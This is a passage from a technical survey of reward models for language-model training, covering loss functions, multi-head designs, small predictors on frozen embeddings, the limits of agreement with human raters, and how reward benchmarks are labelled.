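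Size, training data and the choice of starting model all affected reliance on style. Among Qwen3 models trained on the same comparisons, accuracy on misleading pairs rose from 54.8% at 0.6 billion parameters to 70.1% at 8 billion. The smallest matched INF-ORM, a much larger model, so better data had made up for the difference in size. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 16 points lower than the other model of that size, which was trained on the same comparisons. Qwen3 was also the weaker starting point in NVIDIA's experiment.

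Liu and colleagues did not train a 70-billion-parameter model on their data because of the cost. They expected larger networks to do better still.

### Using the strength of a preference

Regression on ratings and a weighted Bradley-Terry loss did about equally well in Wang and colleagues' matched test. Their annotators rated two answers separately, then picked the better one and recorded how much better it was, from 1 ("slightly") to 3 ("much"). The annotators could not declare a tie but could reject both answers as invalid.

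Three to five people judged most pairs. The team averaged the three most similar judgements, which reduced the influence of outliers. They dropped the 10% of pairs on which these three differed by more than two points, and the 22% whose average rounded to zero. This filtering left 7,118 comparisons and meant that both methods were tested with unusually clean data.

Wang and colleagues tried two ways of using the strength m. The margin loss, which Tan and Monz also used for translations, subtracts m from the gap between the scores. The scaled loss multiplies the Bradley-Terry loss by m.

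Suppose the better answer already scores 2 points higher. The table shows how strongly each loss still pushes the scores apart.

| Loss | Slightly better (m = 1) | Much better (m = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Margin | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Scaled | 0.12 | 0.36 |

The margin loss is based on the assumption that a "much better" answer should score at least about 3 points higher than the other answer, although the annotators' scale has no natural connection with the network's scores. The scaled loss doesn't need this assumption and has the same effect as including a "much better" pair three times in the training data.

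On RewardBench, only the scaled loss improved on the regression model, which scored 93.0.

| Loss | Starting from the language model | Starting from the regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

With 2,985 test prompts, each score has a standard error of about half a point, so even the rise from 93.0 to 93.7 is uncertain. The team then multiplied the change in weights between the regression model and the final model by 1.52. This raised the score to 94.1, but they had tried 28 multipliers, so some of the gain may be luck.

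The evidence for elaborate losses is weak. NVIDIA went back to the plain Bradley-Terry loss for Nemotron-Cascade, although its data recorded how strong each preference was. Liu and colleagues compared reward models built on the same 27-billion-parameter language model and found that every version with a modified loss scored lower on average than the original.

### Separate heads for separate qualities

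A reward model with one scalar head can't show whether an answer scored badly because it was wrong, rude or too long. ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter reward model from 2024, has 19 outputs for different qualities. As Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, explains, a further part of the network, the gate, sets the weight of each quality according to the prompt:

r(x, y) = Σ g(i, x) r(i, x, y)

Here r(i, x, y) is the score for quality i, and g(i, x) is its weight for prompt x. For example, the gate could give safety a high weight when a user asks about poisons and a low weight when a user asks for a poem.

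The final vector has 4,096 numbers, so 19 linear outputs need only about 78,000 of the network's 8 billion weights. Their weighted sum is differentiable with respect to the network's weights and the word vectors, as a single score would be.

Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Pragma-VL*, tested whether separate heads improve accuracy. They used a 7-billion-parameter language model that also accepts images, and scored answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. The right balance between the two depended on the question. They compared three designs:

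- **Single head.** The network predicts only the combined score.
- **Sequential heads.** Two heads first learn helpfulness and harmlessness by regression. The team then freezes them and trains a small network to combine their scores.
- **Parallel heads.** The network learns the separate scores and their combination at the same time, with regression for the first and a Bradley-Terry loss for the second.

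| Design | Accuracy on the combined score | Accuracy on pairs with a large difference |
|---|---|---|
| Single head | 79.1% | 81.4% |
| Sequential heads | 85.5% | 86.8% |
| Parallel heads | 96.3% | 98.7% |

These labels came from GPT-4o, so the test doesn't measure agreement with people. The multi-head designs also had an advantage, because they were trained on separate helpfulness and harmlessness labels, while the single head was trained only on the combined score. That score was a weighted sum of the two, which is the structure the parallel design assumes.

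Wang and colleagues found no gain from separate outputs when they trained reward models on human ratings. A regression model with five outputs, for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, scored 92.4 on RewardBench, while one with a single output for helpfulness scored 93.0. Separate outputs make a score easier to explain, but it isn't clear that they make it match human preferences better.

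### Where the score forms inside the network

A reward model with a scalar head is easier to analyse than an ordinary language model because it has only one output to explain. The score is w · h + b, where h is the sum of what every layer has added to the last token's vector. If we hold the final normalisation fixed, the score splits into one contribution per layer. We can also apply w after an earlier layer to see what the score would have been at that point.

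Nadaf did this for ArmoRM and for an earlier 8-billion-parameter Skywork model with a single head, using about 700 pairs from RewardBench. In the Skywork model, the gap between the two answers' scores reached half its final size only about 90% of the way through the 32 layers, and the last few layers contributed most. In ArmoRM, the gap reached half its final size between 64% and 78% of the way through, depending on the quality tested.

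However, a layer with a large contribution does not necessarily determine which answer scores higher. Nadaf tested this by replacing one component's activity on the preferred answer with its activity on the rejected answer. For a helpfulness pair in the Skywork model, replacements in the first two layers changed the score most, while those in the late layers that had contributed most had almost no effect. The late layers seem to write out a result that depends on earlier processing. The test used only one pair for each quality, so the pattern may not hold generally.

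The Skywork model also used much the same components for helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity, while ArmoRM used more varied ones, which is plausible for a network with separate outputs. But Nadaf analysed the average of ArmoRM's 19 outputs and left out the gate, so the analysis doesn't exactly describe the score ArmoRM gives.

Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, tested what information the final vector contains. They froze existing reward models and trained a linear classifier on the vector to predict labels for six qualities. A 2-billion-parameter reward model, RM-Gemma-2B, reached 71.7% accuracy on helpfulness, compared with 60.1% for a general-purpose language model of similar size. On harmlessness, it reached only 54.5%, compared with 68.7% for the general-purpose model. A reward model can be good at recognising one quality and poor at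 another, and a single accuracy figure would not show this.

The results for complexity and verbosity are less informative. Several very different reward models all scored 90.9% on complexity and 82.2% on verbosity, as we would expect if the classifiers had learned to always give the most common label.

### Reward models that write a judgement

A generative reward model keeps the language model's output layer and outputs its judgment as text, often after an explanation. People can read the explanation, but generating it takes hundreds of tokens. Wang and colleagues estimate that a scalar score takes about as much computation as generating a single token.

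The difference adds up during reinforcement learning. In each training step, NVIDIA sampled eight answers to each of 128 prompts, so a scalar reward model had to score 1,024 answers. A generative model that compared every pair of answers to the same prompt would have to write 3,584 judgements. Some generative models avoid the extra comparisons by scoring answers one at a time, but they still have to write a judgement for each answer.

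Wang and colleagues trained a generative model on their annotators' written explanations, but the explanations did not improve accuracy. The model scored 88.1 on RewardBench, while a version that wrote only which answer was better scored 90.0, still below the scalar models. They suspect that comparing two answers at once is harder than scoring each separately. They also had only about 6,600 training examples, and the explanations had no fixed format.

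Writing more before giving a verdict can help a judge when it can work out the correct answer. The table shows accuracy on JudgeBench, a collection of difficult pairs of answers in which only one is correct. OpenAI's o3-mini is a reasoning model that can spend less or more effort on a question.

| Judge | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, low effort | 63.0% | 69.4% | 83.4% | 83.3% | 74.8% |
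| o3-mini, high effort | 67.5% | 89.8% | 87.5% | 100% | 86.2% |
| Skywork V2, 8 billion, scalar score | 76.6% | 75.5% | 89.3% | 78.6% | 80.0% |

More effort helped most on reasoning and code. The scalar model was better on knowledge, where longer reasoning can't supply a fact the network never learned. It also predicted chatbot users' choices more accurately, scoring 77.3%, compared with 67.7% for GPT-4o and 66.3% for J1-Llama-70B, a language model trained as a judge. These judges date from 2024 and early 2025, and much stronger language models have appeared since, so the ranking may have changed.

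Taking a majority vote over 32 judgements instead of a single judgement raised J1-Llama-70B's accuracy on pairs with a correct answer only from 72.9% to 73.7%, and used 32 times the compute.

A written judgement is not differentiable with respect to the answer, because each word of the explanation is a discrete choice. If the model gives only a label, the label's probability is differentiable because it changes smoothly with the word vectors. Differentiability matters for image and speech generators trained on the reward's gradient, but not for language models trained with policy gradients.

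In Nemotron-Cascade, NVIDIA's 72-billion-parameter scalar reward model improved the policies trained with it on nearly every benchmark but made them worse at following exact instructions, partly because it rewarded qualities that people like even when they conflicted with the instructions. NVIDIA suggests that a large generative reward model could handle such instructions better. But scalar models are not necessarily bad at this, since the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model scored 66.2 on RewardBench 2's test of precise instructions, compared with 55.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a judge.

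## Small reward models and classifiers on frozen features

Developers usually build a chatbot's reward model by retraining an entire language model. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) left the language model unchanged and trained only a small predictor on the vectors it produces, much as Böhm's team had done with frozen BERT. They also asked whether this predictor needs the Bradley-Terry loss.

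### A predictor on stored vectors

The method has four steps:

1. Run each prompt and answer through Gemma 2B, an open language model from Google with about two billion parameters, and store the resulting vector. This vector, called an embedding, has 2,048 numbers.
2. Collect comparisons between answers.
3. Train a small predictor to turn embeddings into scores that fit the comparisons.
4. To score a new answer, compute its embedding and apply the predictor.

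One predictor was a network with layers of 1,024, 512 and 1 units and about 2.6 million weights, roughly a thousandth as many as Gemma 2B. The other was LightGBM, which builds decision trees that each correct errors left by the earlier ones.

Sun and colleagues prove that the scores from a Bradley-Terry network trained on embeddings approach the true scores, up to a constant, as the number of comparisons grows. The main factor in their error bound is n^(−s/(s + d)), where n is the number of comparisons, d is the length of the embedding and s grows with the smoothness of the true reward. If s is 4 and d is 2,048, ten times as much data reduces this factor by less than half a percent, so the proof doesn't explain why the method works with 40,000 comparisons.

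### Order consistency

A developer who generates many answers and keeps the one with the highest score needs only the right order. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 lead to the same choice as scores of 10, 11 and 500. Sun and colleagues call this requirement order consistency. A learned score r̂ is order-consistent with the true reward r if, for any two outputs A and B with different true rewards,

(r̂(A) − r̂(B)) × (r(A) − r(B)) > 0

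The product is positive exactly when both differences have the same sign.

Ranking answers in the right order is not enough for reinforcement learning, because it maximises the average score. For example, if one policy always writes answers that score 2 and another writes answers that score 0 and 3 equally often, the first has the higher average, 2 against 1.5. If the reward model gives the best answers 5 instead of 3, the order stays the same, but the second policy's average rises to 2.5 and training would favour it.

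### Classifying each output separately

The Bradley-Terry loss looks at both outputs in a comparison together. Sun and colleagues' alternative splits the pair and trains an ordinary classifier to predict whether each output was chosen or rejected:

L = −log σ(s(chosen)) − log σ(−s(rejected))

Here s is the classifier's score before the logistic function turns it into a probability. Training raises a chosen output's score and lowers a rejected one's, regardless of the other output's score.

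Suppose three outputs A, B and C have Bradley-Terry strengths of 4, 3 and 1, and people compare each pair 100 times. A beats B about 57 times and C 80 times, and B beats C 75 times. A classifier that perfectly fits these results predicts each output's share of wins, p, so the output's score is log(p/(1 − p)).

| Output | Bradley-Terry score | Wins | Share of wins | Classifier's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
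| A | 1.39 | 137 of 200 | 68.5% | 0.78 |
| B | 1.10 | 118 of 200 | 59.0% | 0.36 |
| C | 0 | 45 of 200 | 22.5% | −1.24 |

Both methods rank A first and C last, but the gaps between scores differ. Putting the classifier's scores into the Bradley-Terry formula gives B an 83% chance of beating C instead of 75%.

The order is right because A is more likely than B to beat any given opponent, so A wins more often when both face similar opponents. This argument doesn't depend on the Bradley-Terry formula.

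The classifier's ranking depends on which opponents each answer faced. Suppose people compare answer A with B 100 times and B with C 300 times, but never A with C. A wins 57% of its comparisons. B wins 43 against A and 225 against C, or 67% of its 400 comparisons, so the classifier ranks B above A. The Bradley-Terry loss still gives the right order because it takes the opponent's score into account. Sun and colleagues mostly paired answers at random, which avoids the problem. In a project like Stiennon's, where later comparisons came from better policies, an answer's opponents would depend on when the policy wrote it.

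In practice, people compare most outputs only once. The classifier therefore learns the share of wins among outputs with similar embeddings.

Sun and colleagues also prove that a model will usually match the true order if it agrees with annotators often enough. However, their overall guarantee exceeds 50% only if that agreement is above 98% of pairs. OpenAI's early reward models agreed with annotators on between 62% and 72%, so the experiments are better evidence than the proof.

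### More than 12,000 runs with simulated raters

The experiments varied seven things.

| Factor | Options |
|---|---|
| Model that wrote the answers | Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, each with and without fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers |
| Prompts | Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets |
| Wrong labels | Six levels, from 5% to 38% |
| Comparisons | 5,000, 10,000, 20,000 or 40,000 |
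| Pairing of answers | Random, similar quality or very different quality |
| Predictor | Bradley-Terry network, classifier network or LightGBM classifier |
| Random seeds | Five |

There are 12,960 possible combinations of the options. The prompts came from Anthropic's human-preference data, but none of the preference labels came from people. Existing reward models, which Sun and colleagues call golden reward models, scored the answers, and these scores stood in for the true reward. A program then chose between answers in the same way as Lee and colleagues' simulated raters. Lowering the rationality constant β produced more wrong labels.

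The test used about 2,000 new prompts from each dataset, with 500 answers per prompt. Each trained predictor selected the answer it ranked highest, and the golden reward model scored that answer. The study therefore measures how well a small predictor can recover another reward model's ranking from noisy labels.

In the main comparison, where 28% to 30% of labels were wrong, the classifiers generally did better than the Bradley-Terry network, and this held at every training set size. The Bradley-Terry network did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong, but its performance fell more than the classifiers' as the share of wrong labels rose.

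The program drew its labels from the Bradley-Terry formula, so the Bradley-Terry network must have done worse because of how the predictors learn from limited, noisy data, not because of a false assumption about raters. Sun and colleagues used the same untuned settings for both networks and expected tuning to improve the results, so tuning could also change the ranking.

Real comparisons probably have an error rate above 10%. Stiennon's raters agreed with one another 72% of the time. If one answer in each pair is truly better and raters make mistakes independently, at least 17% of their labels must have been wrong. Classification might therefore be the better choice if people's mistakes resemble the simulated ones.

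### Comparing answers to different prompts

Two answers from the same model are often about equally good, which makes it hard to label the better one correctly. In Sun and colleagues' model of a rater, if β is 1 and the true scores of a model's answers to a prompt have a standard deviation of 1, only 67% of labels are right. With a standard deviation of 2, 78% are right.

Answers to different prompts tend to differ more than answers to the same prompt, so Sun and colleagues tried pairing answers across prompts. This generally improved all three predictors. The gain was largest when the same-prompt pairs consisted of the two middle-ranked answers out of ten, from which the predictors learned little. There was little difference when the same-prompt pairs consisted of the best and worst answers.

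People may have no basis for choosing between answers to different prompts, such as a recipe and a poem, whereas a program can easily rank them by score. The golden scores may also be unreliable for these comparisons, because a reward model trained on answers to the same prompt has no common zero point across prompts.

### Frozen embeddings against retrained language models

These experiments compared small predictors only with one another. *Reusing Embeddings* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compared a small network with reward models made by retraining GPT-2 and Gemma 2B. The network had fewer than 0.6 million parameters and again used Gemma 2B's embeddings. Between 5% and 45% of the simulated labels were wrong, and training sets ranged from 500 to 10,000 comparisons.

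The small predictors beat the retrained GPT-2 in every setting, and they matched or beat the retrained Gemma 2B when labels were few or unreliable. As the labels became more numerous and accurate, they still kept up with Gemma on harmlessness but fell behind on helpfulness. The frozen embedding probably contains most of what a predictor needs to recognise a harmful answer, while judging helpfulness requires features that only retraining brings out.

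The table shows the time needed to train on 10,000 samples and test on 4,000.

| Reward model | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM on embeddings | CPU | 8 seconds |
| Small network on embeddings | CPU | 28 seconds |
| GPT-2, retrained | One V100 GPU | 15 minutes |
| Gemma 2B, retrained with LoRA | One V100 GPU | 79 minutes |

LoRA trains small added matrices instead of the original weights. The times for the small predictors exclude computing the embeddings, which would take roughly another ten minutes for 14,000 answers on the same GPU. For a single reward model, the small predictors therefore save only a modest amount of time over GPT-2. Researchers who train many reward models on the same answers save far more, because they compute the embeddings only once. The 12,000 runs in the earlier study together took about 50 hours on a machine with 128 CPU cores.

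### Ten models on the same human labels

Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, fine-tuned ten language models with LoRA on real human choices from the public version of Anthropic's comparisons. They used 160,800 pairs for training and 8,550 for testing. Unlike Sun's predictors, these models take the text directly as input.

Oprea and Bâra also gave each model four features of the answer: its length, its toxicity, whether it was a refusal, and how similar in meaning it was to the prompt. The score is

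r(x, y) = w · h + φ · f + (interactions between h and f)

where h is the encoder's vector, f holds the four features, and w and φ are learned weights. The interaction terms let a feature count differently depending on the text. The table gives pairwise accuracy for six of the ten models.

| Model | Parameters | Text only | With features |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3-Large, already a reward model | 435 million | 72% | 83% |
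| Starling-RM | 7 billion | 70% | 79% |
| OpenAssistant's Pythia reward model | 6.9 billion | 69% | 78% |
| DeBERTa-v3-Base | 86 million | 66% | 74% |
| GPT-2 Large, trained on helpfulness | 774 million | 64% | 71% |
| Pythia | 70 million | 60% | 68% |

DeBERTa is an encoder similar to BERT. The large version had the highest accuracy, although two of the models it was compared with were about 16 times its size. With the features, its AUC rose from 0.74 to 0.84. AUC is normally the chance that a randomly drawn preferred answer scores higher than a randomly drawn rejected one, even when they answer different prompts.

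The ten models had different training histories, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of size or architecture. The two multi-billion-parameter models are also much weaker than current reward models.

The gain from the features is surprisingly large, given that several of them barely differed between preferred and rejected answers. Preferred answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, and similarity to the prompt was almost identical in both groups. The refusal detector flagged 72% to 73% of answers in both, so it probably counted many ordinary answers as refusals. Adding similarity alone raised DeBERTa's accuracy from 72% to 77%, and adding toxicity alone raised it to 78%. Oprea and Bâra suggest that features with weak individual effects can help when combined with the text. That is possible, but an encoder that processes the whole answer should already detect much of the same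 information.

F1, another measure of classification accuracy, is exactly 0.02 below AUC in all 20 published results. Separate measurements would be unlikely to differ by the same amount every time, so the results need independent confirmation.

*Your Mouse and Eyes* offers a simpler way to supply such features.

*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) adds each feature's name and value to the encoder's input text.

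### Specialists with 150 and 400 million parameters

*Tiny Reward Models* (Pan, 2025) starts from ModernBERT, a newer encoder also trained to fill in hidden words, and turns each comparison into the same kind of task. The input contains an instruction, two answers numbered 0 and 1, and a sentence naming the better answer with its number hidden. The model predicts a probability for each number and is trained with cross-entropy loss. This worked better than the usual design, a classification head on the encoder's vector.

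Pan trained separate specialists for chat, reasoning and safety, keeping the lower layers frozen. For reasoning, training only a small correction to the weights with DoRA, a variant of LoRA, worked best. The table shows percentage accuracy on RewardBench.

| Model | Parameters | Chat | Reasoning | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three large specialists | 400 million each | 78.8 | 91.2 | 89.3 | 86.4 |
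| Three small specialists | 150 million each | 73.5 | 83.3 | 78.4 | 78.4 |
| One large model for everything | 400 million | 71.0 | 76.7 | 79.2 | 75.6 |
| OpenAssistant's DeBERTa-v3-Large | 400 million | 82.8 | 38.5 | 73.4 | 64.9 |
| Llama3-SteerLM-RM | 70 billion | 89.7 | 90.6 | 92.8 | 91.0 |

The large reasoning specialist matched a model 175 times its size, but on chat it was 11 points behind, and extra training on conversations raised its accuracy only to 83.9%. Pan suspects that larger models do better on chat because their developers had already trained them on conversations.

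Combining the skills in one small model was also difficult. The single large model did worse on average than the three small specialists, and averaging the specialists' weights didn't produce a good general model. A developer who uses specialists must first identify each prompt's type to choose the right one.

The comparison with the 70-billion-parameter model is uneven because Pan's models take both answers as input at once, while the official RewardBench test has reward models score each answer separately. Pan's format also gives no score for a single answer, so ranking several answers requires comparing them in pairs, as in *PEAR*. The format doesn't guarantee that a model will pick the same answer when the order of the two is swapped.

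The DeBERTa model in this table did best in Oprea and Bâra's study. It predicts crowdworkers' choices between chat answers fairly well, but it picks the better answer on reasoning questions only 38.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

### Small language models as judges

Small models do badly when developers just ask them for a verdict. According to *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026), performance on RewardBench 2 falls by 41% when the judge is a language model with 8 billion parameters or fewer. FLIP, the paper's alternative method, did substantially better than ordinary judging in tests on 13 small models. Skywork's reward models showed that training on comparisons also helps at these sizes.

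### Cost per scored output

The table gives approximate times per output, calculated from published totals except for the ModernBERT figures.

| Task | Time per output |
|---|---|
| Score an answer with a retrained two-billion-parameter model, V100 GPU | More than 60 milliseconds |
| Compute a Gemma 2B embedding, V100 GPU | 41 milliseconds |
| Score a stored embedding with a small network | Less than 0.06 milliseconds |
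| Process a text of up to 512 tokens with a large ModernBERT | 0.69 milliseconds |
| The same with a base-size ModernBERT | 0.48 milliseconds |

The ModernBERT times come from *Polish ModernBERT* (2026), which tested Polish-language encoders rather than reward models. Hardware and text lengths differ between studies, so only the large differences in the table are meaningful.

A small predictor takes very little compute once the embedding exists, but computing the embedding for a new answer usually requires a pass through the language model. If the same model generates the answer and supplies the embedding, no extra pass is needed, because the model computes the vector while generating the answer. This suits a developer who generates several answers with a fixed model and keeps the best. During reinforcement learning, changes to the policy's weights also change its embeddings. A predictor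 fitted to the old embeddings could become inaccurate, so the developer would have to keep a frozen copy of the language model and run every answer through it.

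## What agreement with human raters measures, and how high it can go

Ouyang and colleagues' reward model predicted 72.4% of its contractors' choices, and the contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Higher accuracy was probably still possible, because a model can match individual raters more often than they match one another. How much more often depends on why the raters disagree.

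### When raters make random mistakes

Suppose every pair has one answer that all raters would prefer if they judged without error, and each rater independently picks this shared answer 85% of the time. Two raters agree when both pick it or both miss it:

0.85² + 0.15² = 0.7225 + 0.0225 = 74.5%

A model that always picks the shared answer agrees with a rater 85% of the time, because that is how often the rater picks it too. The table shows the same figures for other judges, assuming that everyone's mistakes are independent.

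| Judge | Picks the shared answer | Matches one rater | Matches the majority of three other raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another rater | 85% | 74.5% | 80.7% |
| A good model | 90% | 78.0% | 85.1% |
| A vote among three raters | 93.9% | 80.7% | 88.6% |
| A perfect model | 100% | 85.0% | 93.9% |

The good model exceeds the agreement rate between raters by 3.5 points, but a vote among three people does better. Learning from many raters averages out their individual mistakes, as a vote does, so a model can exceed inter-rater agreement without any insight that people lack. It also learns the mistakes that raters share. If all of them favour long answers, a model that also favours long answers will be more accurate when measured against their ratings.

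Real pairs vary in difficulty, which lowers the limit. If a share p of raters prefers the more popular answer in a pair, no model can match more than p of them, and two raters agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². If p is the same for every pair, an agreement rate a implies

p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

For Ouyang's agreement rate of 72.6%, this gives a limit of 83.6%. At the other extreme, where raters are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, the limit equals the agreement rate. So the highest accuracy Ouyang's model could have reached was between 72.6% and 83.6%.

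Researchers sometimes treat the rate at which annotators agree with each other as the limit on a reward model's accuracy. In *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) put the ceiling for older preference test sets at 60% to 70% because annotators disagree. But several reward models in their results averaged about 75% across four such sets, so at least one set must have a ceiling above 70%.

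### When raters want different things

Suppose nobody makes mistakes, but 60% of raters prefer short answers and 40% prefer long ones. Two raters drawn at random agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), and a model that always picks the short answer matches 60% of raters. Raters who all prefer short answers but make random mistakes 40% of the time would produce the same figures.

Collecting more labels per pair removes random mistakes, but it would only measure the 60–40 split between groups more precisely. A model given each rater's group could predict every label in that split, though this information would not help it predict random mistakes.

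Asking the same raters twice helps to show whether they disagree because their preferences differ or because they make random mistakes. Raters with stable preferences repeat their choices, while random mistakes make raters disagree with themselves as often as with others. Kreutzer's students agreed with themselves more than with one another, which suggests that they had different standards as well as making mistakes, but there were too few students to be sure.

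Because raters have different values, a model's accuracy also depends on which raters it is tested against. If 60% of one group prefers short answers but only 40% of another does, a model that favours short answers will be 60% accurate for the first group and 40% accurate for the second.

A single score per answer sometimes cannot represent what most raters prefer, even when every rater is consistent. Suppose a third of raters rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds of raters then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can put A above B, B above C and C above A. The best scores agree with the majority on two of the three pairs and match 56% of choices, while picking the majority's favourite in each pair would match 67%.

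### Predicting how opinion divides

Accuracy doesn't show whether a model's predictions reflect divided opinion among raters. If 70% of people prefer A, a model that gives A a 70% chance is as accurate as one that gives it a 95% chance. Their cross-entropy losses differ, averaging 0.61 for the first model and 0.93 for the second.

If 70% of ratings favor answer A over answer B, a Bradley-Terry model can learn this by setting the gap between their scores to 0.85. But the gap is the same whether everyone slightly prefers A or two groups have strong, opposite preferences. To tell these cases apart, a model must predict more than one number per answer.

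Quantile regression is one way to do this. The network predicts several quantiles of the score, such as the value that 90% of ratings fall below. The loss for a quantile τ is

L = τ (y − q) if the rating y is above the prediction q, and (1 − τ)(q − y) otherwise

In quantile regression with τ = 0.9, the loss for predicting one point too low is nine times the loss for predicting one point too high, so training raises the prediction until about 90% of ratings are below it. Nicolai Dorka used quantile regression for QRM-Gemma-2-27B, a 27-billion-parameter reward model. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reports an average score of 76.7 for this model, compared with 75.8 for an earlier Skywork model of the same size and family. The benchmark tests whether a model picks correct answers, so the result doesn't show whether the predicted spread matches the spread of people's opinions.

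The image model HPSv3 also predicts a spread, but it learned from few examples of divided opinion because its training data included only pairs on which raters strongly agreed. Fitting a separate reward to each user, as in *Personalize at Test Time*, avoids the problem but requires enough choices from each user.

### How the test changes the figure

A reward model's accuracy can vary greatly between tests. Ouyang's model was slightly less accurate at predicting the ratings of contractors whose ratings it had not been trained on, and Stiennon's was much less accurate on summaries written by the policy trained with it. Accuracy also depends on the prompts, because the training data may include a test's prompts or close copies of them.

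Leaving out pairs that are close in quality raises a model's measured accuracy. Suppose a model is right on 90% of 60 clear pairs and 55% of 40 close ones. Its overall accuracy is 76%, but it would score 90% on a test without the close pairs. Many tests drop some close pairs by excluding ties. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) instead left out pairs with a large difference in quality, to keep their benchmark, *RMB*, difficult.

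Measured agreement also depends on the number of raters per label. In the table of random mistakes, the perfect model scores 85% against single raters and 93.9% against majorities of three. A developer could therefore raise measured agreement by almost nine points by replacing single labels with majority votes, without changing the model.

The number of answers per question has a large effect on accuracy. If a model ranks the best answer above any one wrong answer 90% of the time, and these results are independent, it ranks the best answer above all three when there are three wrong answers 73% of the time (0.9³). In Zhou and colleagues' tests of helpfulness, GPT-4o was right on 81.5% of pairs but picked the best of several answers 63.9% of the time.

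### Where the benchmarks' labels come from

Most of the pairs in RewardBench, which Lambert and colleagues built, come from existing datasets or were designed so that one answer is better. The code pairs compare a correct program with a version that has bugs. In the safety pairs, a refusal usually counts as better than a harmful answer, but when a harmless prompt contains alarming words, the helpful answer counts as better. Some of the chat pairs compare a strong language model with a weak one, so a reward model can score well on them by recognising the stronger model's writing. People checked the labels rather than choosing freely between two answers. The original version also included older collections of human choices, at half the weight of the other sections.

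RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished requests from chatbot users. For most prompts, a reward model must rank one good answer above three bad ones. Malik and colleagues labelled each subject differently:

| Subject | How the team decided which answers were good |
|---|---|
| Facts | Two language models judged each answer, and the team kept it only if they agreed |
| Precise instructions | Software checked the instruction, and people checked the rest of the answer |
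| Mathematics | A majority vote among generated solutions, then a manual check of every example |
| Safety | GPT-4o applied written rules, then people checked every example |
| Staying on topic | The bad answers responded to a slightly altered prompt |
| Questions with several right answers | The team wrote and checked them by hand |

Leading models scored 20 points or more lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. Models now choose among four answers instead of two, which could account for much of the drop, so the drop doesn't measure how much harder the new prompts are.

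*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations. It includes 16,038 fresh votes by 6,120 users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. Ties don't count towards accuracy. A separate part of the benchmark has 2,555 prompts, each with 32 answers that software marked as correct or incorrect.

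| Benchmark | Prompts | Basis of the labels | Fresh human choices? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Mostly from existing datasets | Known errors, refusals, stronger against weaker models, earlier ratings | No, apart from older choices in one section |
| RewardBench 2 | Mostly new, from chatbot users | Correctness, checked by software, language models and people | No |
| Preference Proxy Evaluations, votes | New, from chatbot users | One user's vote per pair | Yes |
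| Preference Proxy Evaluations, correctness | From existing tests | Software checks | No |
| RMB | From chatbot users | GPT-4's scores | No |

Zhou and colleagues checked how well the labels in RMB and RewardBench match people's choices by asking three annotators to compare a random sample of 200 pairs. On helpfulness, the annotators agreed with GPT-4's labels in RMB 75.4% of the time. They agreed with RewardBench's labels 74.8% of the time on helpfulness and 89.1% on harmlessness.

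By 2025, several reward models scored about 95% on RewardBench, far above the 74.8%. Some of the disagreements were probably the annotators' mistakes, since people easily miss subtle errors, and the sample was small. Even so, a RewardBench score mostly measures how well a model recognises the kinds of error chosen for the benchmark, so a score of 95% doesn't mean that the model would match people's choices 95% of the time.

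Accuracy on real votes is much lower. On difficult prompts in Preference Proxy Evaluations, the best reward model in 2024 predicted 66.6% of votes, and a panel of language models predicted 68.6%. Liu and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model later reached 77.3% in a test on chatbot users' choices. The highest possible accuracy on Preference Proxy Evaluations is unknown because each pair of responses has only one vote, so we can't calculate how often users would agree with one another.

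### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

Accuracy matters to developers only if a more accurate reward model trains a better policy. Frick and colleagues tested whether it does by using nine reward models to train the same language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and asking people to judge the results.

The experiment used 8,000 prompts, mostly from Chatbot Arena, with 16 sampled answers to each. Each reward model scored all the answers. The answer it scored highest became the preferred answer in a training pair, and one drawn at random from its ranking became the rejected answer. The team then trained language models on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which does not use reinforcement learning. In September 2024, Chatbot Arena users cast 12,190 votes comparing the nine trained models and three without this training.

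The table combines the paper's results with figures from the team's summary, *Preference Proxy Evaluations*. The third column shows how closely each reward model's ranking of 20 chatbots matched the users' ranking (Spearman correlation). The last column gives a Bradley-Terry rating, on a scale like chess ratings. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was rated 1178.

| Reward model | Accuracy on votes, hard prompts | Match with users' ranking of chatbots | Accuracy on correct answers | Rating of the trained model |
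|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 69% | 1216 |
| Athene 8B | 64.6% | 0.91 | 62% | 1209 |
| InternLM2 7B | 62.1% | 0.76 | 60% | 1204 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 64% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 60.6% | 0.89 | 61% | 1189 |
| Skywork 8B | 62.4% | 0.88 | 61% | 1176 |
| Skywork 27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 56% | 1173 |
| InternLM2 20B | 61.0% | 0.76 | 63% | 1173 |
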